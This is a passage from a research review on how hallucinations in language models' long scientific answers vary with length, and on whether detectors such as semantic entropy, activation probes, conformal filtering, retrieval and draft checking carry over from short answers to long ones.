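Longer scientific answers tend to explain more, so they probably contain more unsupported links between facts. A list of twelve facts about imatinib needs no "because" or "therefore", but an explanation built from the same facts might need several. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a test for hallucination detectors, includes causal explanations among the details that models add without support, but it does not address length.

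Nobody seems to have measured whether each link becomes less reliable in a longer answer. Even setting length aside, the data are thin, as the CAP analysis includes only 19 questions about causes or consequences, 10 of which drew an answer with an error. Checkers that split an answer into small facts would also miss many false links. VeriScore illustrates this with an example about Chuck Norris's reputation. A comparison of short and long answers using such a checker could therefore show no change in the error rate even if the reasoning had deteriorated.

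In *Lost in Stories*, the number of contradictions per page stayed about constant as the stories got longer. Contradictions could in theory grow much faster than length, because the number of pairs of statements does, but most pairs have no real chance of conflicting. For example, a statement about chromosomes cannot contradict one about a trial's comparison group.

Scientific answers may behave differently from fiction. A model that has learned that the IRIS comparison group took interferon and cytarabine will probably name those drugs every time. A model that is guessing may give a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when Kalai and colleagues asked for a birthday. Within one answer, however, the model's earlier text is part of its input, so it can also repeat a mistake, making the answer consistent but no more accurate.

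The scientific studies described above do not settle the matter, because neither counts contradictions between sentences in the same answer. Miyai and colleagues count contradictions between a generated paper and the original, and Li and colleagues count those between a claim and the retrieved abstracts.

### Omissions

Omissions are the one kind of error that should become less common as an answer grows. If a specialist lists twelve essential points about imatinib, an answer with six claims must leave out at least half of them, while one with thirty has room for all twelve.

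The evidence for this is indirect. If the number of claims was proportional to length, GPT-4o's 500-word biographies contained about 4.8 times as many correct claims as its 100-word ones, so most readers would probably find fewer gaps in them. But a longer answer can still miss important points if the model fills the space with side issues. In the paper-writing experiment, better information reduced both omissions and errors. With the longer summary, Sonnet 4.6's average score for covering the original's key points rose from 3.83 to 4.17 out of 5, and the number of major contradictions fell.

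Before designing their categories, Li and colleagues examined 136 pieces of user feedback. The most common problem, at 34.6%, was that an answer missed the main concept. Factual errors and overly general answers each accounted for 21.3%, and unrelated references for 11.8%. People who send feedback are not a random sample and may easily miss plausible falsehoods, so the true proportions could differ. But shortening answers to reduce false claims may cause more of them to miss the main concept.

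Dropped qualifications are also omissions, but unlike missing findings, they become more numerous as an answer gets longer. Suppose every finding in an answer needs one condition, such as the stage of disease, and the model leaves out 20% of these conditions. An answer with 3 findings lacks 0.6 conditions on average, and an answer with 15 lacks 3. If a complete answer would have 16 findings, the longer answer has 1 missing finding instead of 13, but five times as many missing conditions. A single figure for omissions would hide the increase in missing conditions.

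### Do the kinds of error go together?

SciFactCheck suggests that different kinds of error don't all rise and fall together, so researchers can't measure one and infer the rest. Abu Ahmad and colleagues gave 18 models 2,500 prompts, covering 500 concepts in each of five fields with one prompt per concept, and measured three types of hallucination. Two automatic checkers estimated how many claims had support. The researchers estimated overclaiming from how certain the wording sounded and how much probability the model had assigned to its own words. They asked for references in a separate prompt and looked them up in Crossref.

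Across 15,000 answers from six of the models, most correlations between these measures were close to zero. Answers with well-supported claims were no more likely than others to cite real references, and confident wording did not predict higher or lower accuracy.

Noise in the measures may account for some of this. Even the two checkers that both measured support for claims correlated at only 0.22. If that is a rough guide to each checker's reliability, a true correlation of 0.3 between supported claims and real references would appear as about 0.14 (0.3 × √0.22), even if the reference measure were perfect. The results are good evidence against a strong connection between the three types, but they don't rule out a modest one.

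The study also compared seven models trained on scientific text with the general models they were built from. As a group, the scientific models made fewer supported claims and gave fewer valid references. They also assigned lower probability to their own words, yet their wording was slightly more certain. The researchers suggest that the extra training taught the models the assertive style of scientific papers without the knowledge behind it.

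These differences were mostly small. On a scale from 1 to 6, the typical certainty score was 4.87 for the scientific models and 4.84 for the general ones, and in two of the seven pairs the scientific model sounded less certain. There were also exceptions on accuracy, such as OpenScholar, which can retrieve papers and had a higher VeriScore than the Llama model it came from. The most consistent result was that scores for references fell in all seven pairs.

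SciFactCheck cannot show whether any type of error grows with length, because Abu Ahmad and colleagues asked for 200 words every time to make the scores comparable. The models' average lengths still ranged from 112 to 264 words, but the models also differ in size and training, so comparing these averages would not isolate the effect of length. The average number of references per prompt varied more, from 0.2 for one model to 12.5 for another. But the reference score combines the share of references that are valid with the number that are valid, up to a limit of five, so it does not isolate the error rate.

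Researchers could test which errors grow with length by requesting answers of 200, 500 and 1,000 words to the same prompts, with citations in the text, and having specialists label each error by kind. They would need to report invented references per citation, wrong numbers per number stated, overstatements per finding and omissions per essential point. Some kinds of error are rare, so the test would have to be large. If 2% of stated numbers were wrong in short answers, researchers would need about 1,100 numbers at each length to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4% in longer ones.

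The table summarises the evidence for each kind of error. "None found" means we found no controlled study of length in scientific answers, so the entries beside it are based on reasoning or related evidence.

| Kind of error | Number in a longer answer | Rate per opportunity | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented references | Rises with the number of citations | No consistent change between 10 and 30 citations in *GhostCite* | One experiment, on citations per prompt and not length of prose |
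| Real references that do not support the claim | Probably rises with the number of citations | Unknown | None found |
| Wrong numbers and other specifics | Probably rises as the answer gives more detail | Unknown | None found; Miyai and colleagues show that supplying more detail cuts the number |
| Overclaiming and dropped qualifications | Probably rises with the number of findings | Unknown, and could fall if the model uses the space for conditions | None found |
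| Unsupported causal or linking statements | Probably rises as the answer explains more | Unknown | None found |
| Contradictions within the answer | Probably rises | Unknown in science; roughly steady per page in stories | None found in science; weak evidence from fiction |
| Omissions of essential points | Probably falls | Probably falls, since the list of essential points stays the same | None found in science; indirect evidence from biographies |

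## Whether methods that control short answers work on long ones

Many methods for controlling hallucination were first developed for questions with one brief answer. They usually score how likely the answer is to be wrong, so they must score each claim in a long answer. They can fail on long answers because the scores become less accurate, or because even fairly accurate scores leave too many errors or too little text.

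### Asking the same question again

A model that knows a fact should give the same answer every time, while a model that is guessing will often vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a widely used detector. They ask the model a question ten times and group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, so "BCR-ABL" and "Imatinib inhibits BCR-ABL" count as one. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

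SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

P(c) is the probability of group *c*. A simpler version of the method estimates it as the share of answers in that group. If all ten answers name BCR-ABL, the entropy is 0. If nine name BCR-ABL and one names KIT, it is 0.33. If all ten answers differ, it is 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers.

In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. They call such arbitrary errors confabulations. Their method cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time, such as a misconception it learned from its training text.

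Researchers usually compare detectors by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy was tested on answers about one sentence long, over 30 combinations of models and question sets, including one set on the life sciences. Its average AUC was 0.79, compared with about 0.69 or 0.70 for three alternatives.

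Grouping works less well as answers get longer. Suppose a model writes ten one-sentence answers about imatinib, and one mentions the ATP pocket while another mentions the type of leukaemia. Neither implies the other, so they fall into different groups even if both are true. If all ten answers fall into separate groups, the simpler version of semantic entropy returns 2.30 regardless of their content. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the length of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and the number of groups, even though the answers averaged only about four words. They replaced the groups with a measure of how similar the answers are to one another. This measure did better than semantic entropy on question answering, summaries and translation, but they did not test it on answers of several sentences.

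Farquhar and colleagues had already designed a different procedure for paragraphs. A language model splits the paragraph into claims and, for each one, writes six questions that the claim could answer. For the claim that the IRIS trial compared imatinib with interferon alfa plus cytarabine, one question might be what the comparison group took. The original model answers every question three times in as few words as possible. The claim's score is the entropy of the three answers and the original claim together, averaged over the six questions. Having the model rewrite each sentence would not work, because it might describe a person's family one time and profession the next.

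This procedure turns a long answer into a set of short questions. The researchers tested it on 150 claims, 45 of them wrong, from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people. It detected the errors better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

But the long-answer version takes much more computation than the short one. A short answer needs ten samples, while a twelve-claim answer needs 216 extra replies (12 × 6 × 3), plus splitting the text, writing the questions and comparing the replies. Poorly aimed questions were the main source of mistakes. The instructions also ask for questions that a name, place or thing could answer, and such questions are better at catching a wrong drug or date than a missing qualification. For example, if a claim about the 76% response rate leaves out the stage of the disease, a model is unlikely to write a question about the stage.

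### Detectors that mostly notice length

Some detectors may succeed on short questions partly because of answer length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested several of them on answers from two small models and found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones. It then used length alone as a detector. The table gives average AUCs over three sets of short questions. EigenScore measures how much a model's internal activity varies when it answers the same question repeatedly.

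| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| EigenScore | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Average length of repeated answers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Variation in length of repeated answers | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Length of one answer | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Semantic entropy was still the best of these, but for each model it only slightly outperformed a length measure. EigenScore correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so it may have been measuring little besides length. Part of the link between length and error probably comes from the labelling, because the study counted refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal is usually longer than a name or a date.

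Answer length cannot show which claim in a long answer is wrong, because all the claims, like the twelve about imatinib, are in the same answer. Length also depends on what the user asked for, so a detector that scores well on short questions by flagging wordy replies could lose much of its accuracy on essays.

*The Illusion of Progress* also found that a common grading method favoured some detectors. Many earlier studies marked an answer as correct if enough of its words overlapped with the answer key. On one question set, the AUC of a detector that uses Mistral's word probabilities dropped from 0.85 to 0.58 when a language model graded the answers instead.

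### Reading the model's internal activity

A model computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token it reads or writes. A probe is a small program that learns to predict from these numbers whether the model is making something up. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score each token as the model writes it. These probes need no repeated sampling and no search while the model is running.

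The simplest probe multiplies each activation *h* from a layer near the end of the model by a learned weight *w*, adds the results to a constant *b*, and converts the total to a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's layers.

On a short question, the probe has to classify only one answer. In a long text it has to identify which words are wrong, so Obeso and colleagues needed labels within the text. They had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web and mark each "entity", such as a name, date, quantity or citation, as supported or not. An entity's score is the highest the probe gives to any of its tokens. The training texts included legal cases, biographies and about 1,000 requests for referenced answers on research topics. The table shows AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.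 TriviaQA is a set of short trivia questions. The probes were not trained on HealthBench.

| Detector | LongFact (long) | HealthBench (long) | TriviaQA (short) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The probes did much better than semantic entropy on long text. However, Obeso and colleagues computed semantic entropy by having the model continue its text ten times from just before each entity, rather than by using Farquhar and colleagues' question-writing procedure.

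Every detector also scored higher on short answers, but the short test was easier. It included only questions that the model had answered correctly in all five attempts or wrongly in all five, and left out borderline cases where the model was sometimes right. The gap between 0.90 and 0.98 therefore doesn't measure the effect of length.

A separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B avoids this problem by comparing two kinds of probe on the same test. When tested on short answers, probes trained only on long text came within 0.05 AUC of those trained on short answers. When tested on long text, probes trained on short answers stayed about 0.10 AUC behind those trained on long text, regardless of the number of training examples. This is the most direct evidence that a detector developed for short answers does not fully carry over to long ones. Researchers would prefer to train on short answers because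 they are far cheaper to label. The gap on long text may arise partly because the short-answer training data lacked the borderline cases.

The cost of labelling long text is less of an obstacle because probes transferred well between models. A probe trained on one model usually came within 0.02 to 0.04 AUC of its normal performance when applied to another model's text.

A probe with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms. When the LoRA probe was set to flag 10% of correct entities in LongFact answers, it caught 72% of the wrong ones. In an answer with 28 correct entities and two wrong ones, it would on average flag 2.8 correct entities and 1.4 wrong ones. On TriviaQA, it caught 95% of wrong answers at the same false alarm rate.

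Long answers also need a different response to a flagged token. Obeso and colleagues tried having the model stop and decline to answer as soon as a token's score passed a threshold. On SimpleQA, this made the remaining answers more accurate, but a meaningful cut in hallucinations also removed about half of the correct answers. The same rule would work far worse on essays. If each correct entity had an independent 10% chance of triggering a false alarm, the rule would stop almost every fully correct answer containing 30 entities.

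The labels are imperfect too. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, their labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the correct entities. Some errors also involve no false entity. "Imatinib inhibits KIT, so T315I causes resistance" contains a real drug, a real kinase and a real mutation, but a false explanation. They note that their labels sometimes cover such phrases, but the method mainly targets names, dates and numbers.

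### Deleting claims until the rest is probably right

None of these detectors determines how suspicious a claim must be before the system deletes it. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) sets that threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past errors to put a limit on future ones. The user chooses a tolerated error rate *α*, and the method aims to ensure that everything left in an answer is correct with probability at least 1 − *α*.

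On a short question, the system can back off to something vaguer. If a model is unsure which farm Abraham Lincoln was born on, it can name only the state. A long answer can become less specific by losing claims. The method has four steps:

1. Collect *n* example questions, have the model answer them, and split the answers into claims.
2. Give every claim a confidence score and have people label it right or wrong.
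3. For each answer, record the highest score that any wrong claim received. Only a threshold at or above this score removes all of that answer's errors.
4. Sort these *n* numbers from lowest to highest and use the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. In new answers, keep only the claims that score above it.

Suppose the highest-scoring errors in nine example answers about drugs have scores of 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, where 0 means that the answer had no errors. For an 80% guarantee, the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.70, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. If a new answer on imatinib names the enzyme BCR-ABL with a score of 0.98 and gives the 76% response rate with a score of 0.60, the system keeps the enzyme and deletes the rate, even though the rate is correct.

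A 90% guarantee would raise the threshold to 0.90. A 95% guarantee would require the tenth of nine numbers, which does not exist, so the system would have to delete everything and always return an empty answer. It would need at least 19 examples to avoid this.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 hand-labelled answers per data set. Their best practical way to score a claim was to generate five more answers and count how many repeated it. Filtering with this score raised the share of biographies with no errors from about 25% to about 80%, but removed roughly half the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. In one biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filtering removed his birth date and award nominations but kept his newspaper, books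 and teaching.

### Why long answers lose more

To remove every error from an answer, the threshold has to be higher than the score of the most convincing error, and an answer with more errors is more likely to contain a convincing one. Suppose 5% of wrong claims score above some threshold. If an answer has one wrong claim, that claim stays in 5% of the time. If an answer has six, at least one stays in 26% of the time, assuming the scores are independent. Bringing this back to 5% requires a stricter threshold that only 0.85% of wrong claims pass, which also removes more true claims.

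Filtering can remove much of an answer's content even when a current model has access to documents. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) let GPT-6 Luna search a Wikipedia collection up to three times before answering, then filtered its claims. They used 60 questions from each of three short-question sets, set the threshold on half the questions and tested it on the other half, and repeated the split 100 times. The table shows the results for a 95% target.

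| Question set | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Remaining answers that were fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% |

Before filtering, 65% of the answers to Natural Questions were fully supported. After filtering, about 15% of the questions had a non-empty, fully supported answer (0.17 × 0.89). The filter met its target largely by deleting whole answers, because an empty answer contains no errors and counts as a success.

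Two features of this experiment made the losses worse. The confidence score measured how similar a claim was to the retrieved passages, not whether the passages supported it, and a false statement about the IRIS trial would be about as similar to the trial report as a true one. The threshold was also set using only 30 answers, so a 95% target required it to be as high as the highest score of any unsupported claim in them. A better scoring method and more examples should preserve more content, but the experiment shows that a guarantee alone does not make an answer useful.

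Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, also found many empty or nearly empty answers at high targets, this time with openly available models that had been given the relevant material. An empty answer to a short question at least amounts to "I don't know", but an account of a drug with the resistance mutation and relapse rate deleted could be accurate and still make the drug look far too good.

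### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires the example questions and the new ones to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mix and their order makes no difference. If the threshold was set on biographies, the guarantee doesn't cover questions about leukaemia trials. Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee failed when the new questions differed from the examples or when misleading material was added.

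The guarantee also holds only on average. If two thirds of the questions concern familiar drugs and the rest concern rare diseases, the system can meet an 80% target with error-free answers to 95% of the drug questions but only 50% of the disease questions. The share of correct answers also depends on which examples the developer happens to collect. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, it varied between random splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

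Here, a claim counts as correct if the people labelling the examples judged it correct. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier work by paid crowd workers. The tests of automatic checkers showed that specialists often disagree about scientific claims, so a guarantee for scientific answers would be only as reliable as labels that specialists may dispute.

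The original method also judges each claim on its own. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, show why this causes trouble in a mathematical solution. In one answer, the method removed the false steps but also a correct equation that a later step relied on, so the argument no longer made sense even though every remaining line was true.

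Their version uses GPT-4o to draw a graph that links each claim to the ones it depends on. The filter keeps a claim only if it also keeps the claims that support it, and it sets its threshold for the whole connected argument. In an explanation of imatinib resistance, it should keep "T315I stops the drug from binding" only if it also keeps the statement of where the drug binds. If that statement is false and the filter deletes it, the filter also deletes the conclusions that depend on it.

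On mathematics problems, this method met a 90% target while keeping at least 80% of the claims, a far smaller loss than in the biographies. But mathematics is a favourable case, because each step either follows from the previous ones or does not. Rubin-Toles and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as deducible depends on the reader. Two doctors could easily disagree about whether a trial result follows from a drug's mechanism or needs its own evidence.

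### Stating doubt instead of deleting

A model could keep a doubtful claim and mark it as uncertain, but in a long answer it has to attach the warning to the right claim.

*UNCLE* (2025) compares how well models express uncertainty in short and long answers, using prompts that tell them to do so whenever they are unsure of something. On the test's measure of factual accuracy, GPT-4 scored 84.2% in short answers and 76.9% in long ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 86.7% and 75.3%. GPT-3.5, DeepSeek and Llama 3 8B also did worse in long answers.

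Instructing models to admit doubt seems to have had little effect on short answers either. The test's UUR score, which concerns uncertainty about facts a model does not know, was at most 6% for all five models in both formats. GPT-4 scored higher on long answers than on short ones (6.0% compared with 3.1%), while Claude scored lower (1.0% compared with 2.8%). These models are old, and later training methods, such as the one in *Think Through Uncertainty*, aim to give each claim an accurate confidence level.

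Obeso and colleagues noticed that some versions of their LoRA probe, trained with few limits on how much the model could change, made the model more likely to admit uncertainty in its text. This side effect may be useful, but they saw it only in individual examples and did not measure it systematically.

### Supplying sources

Unlike the methods above, retrieval can add knowledge that the model lacks. For a short question, the system searches for a passage and gives it to the model to answer from, and one good passage is often enough. A long account of imatinib needs a source for the mechanism, another for the trial, perhaps another for relapse after treatment, and a way to match each claim to the right source.

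Systems built for science therefore search more than once. OpenScholar, for example, retrieves passages from a large collection of open-access papers, writes a draft with citations, criticises it, searches for what is missing and revises the draft.

Good sources can make up for a weak model. Chen and colleagues asked models to write biographies of little-known people and gave them each person's Wikipedia page. With the page, the small open model Qwen3 4B did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 at including enough correct information. This strongly supports the view that missing knowledge causes many of the errors. But the researchers always supplied the right page, which a real system would have to find.

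Models also invent facts when they are given documents to answer from. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, generated documents from a database of made-up facts, then asked 35 open models about people, things and details that the documents did not mention. Any specific answer about a missing person or thing had to be invented. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the lowest rate of invented answers to these questions was 1.19%. With 200,000 tokens, every model tested invented answers more than 10% of the time.

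That increase matters for science because an answer that draws on twenty papers needs far more source text than one that draws on a single page. But part of the increase may come from differences in which models were tested at each length. Only 11 of the 35 were tested with 200,000 tokens, and GLM 4.5, one of the most reliable at 32,000, was not among them. Roig works for a company that sells AI systems to businesses, but the scoring needed no human or AI judge. The questions were short, so the study shows the effect of longer sources, not longer answers.

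Finding facts and not inventing them also turned out to be separate skills. In one comparison, Qwen3 235B answered 89% of all questions correctly but invented answers to 23% of those about missing information. GLM 4.5 answered 97% correctly and invented answers to less than 2% of those about missing information. So a developer who chose a model for its ability to find the right passage could still get one that invents answers when the information is missing.

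Unsupported claims can remain after retrieval, even with a newer model. In Rehman and Yeh's unfiltered results, GPT-6 Luna chose its own follow-up searches, yet about a third of its answers to Natural Questions contained at least one unsupported claim. Some of those claims may have been true, and GPT-6 Luna judged its own answers. In HALLUHARD, many claims in research answers also remained unsupported after web search.

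### Checking the draft

A system can also check its answer against evidence after writing it, then correct any claims that fail. The one-line reply "BCR-ABL" needs one check, but a long answer has to be split into claims, and the system has to search for evidence on each claim and judge it before the reader sees anything. Obeso and colleagues note that one sentence can produce dozens of claims, each needing several searches.

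The cost of checking an answer rises with the number of claims. At $1.16 per claim, the GPT-4.1 version of the *DeepFact* checker would cost about $14 for the twelve claims about imatinib and $116 for a report with 100 claims. Zhao and colleagues' evaluator was far cheaper, but its brief searches would often miss evidence in the full text of a paper.

Correcting an error can also leave behind text that depends on it. If a draft says that the IRIS comparison group took a placebo and then explains why a placebo was ethical, the explanation needs to be revised or removed too. A checker that assesses each claim separately may leave it in, because a general statement about placebos in cancer trials can be accurate on its own.

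### The case that these methods are enough

The best argument for optimism is that a long answer can be broken into short questions, so better control of short answers should improve long ones too. Farquhar and colleagues' procedure breaks answers up this way. Probes trained on long text worked on medical conversations outside their training data, and they transferred between models. Retrieval can supply missing facts, and conformal filtering more than tripled the share of biographies without errors. Developers can also combine methods, for example by using a probe that needs few resources to choose which claims to check with a search that needs more.

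A rough calculation shows how much that combination might help. Suppose an answer has 30 claims, three of them wrong, and a probe catches 72% of the wrong claims while flagging 10% of the right ones, as in the LongFact test. The probe would flag about five claims, and checking them at *DeepFact*'s price would cost about $6, instead of $35 for all 30. If the search corrected every flagged error and introduced no new ones, the error rate per claim would fall from 10% to 2.8%.

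Even if the method worked equally well on each claim in short and long answers, most long answers would still contain an error. The share of answers with an error would fall from 10% to 2.8% with one claim per answer, and from 96% to 57% with 30 independent claims. The 57% would be lower if errors clustered, and lower still with a more accurate probe.

The calculation is also optimistic because it treats each claim as a single name, date or number. If an answer gives the 76% response rate but omits the stage of disease, the drug and the number are still real, and repeated sampling may well return 76% every time. A search for the figure would lead to the IRIS trial, but the checker would detect the omission only by comparing the patients in the trial with those the sentence implies.
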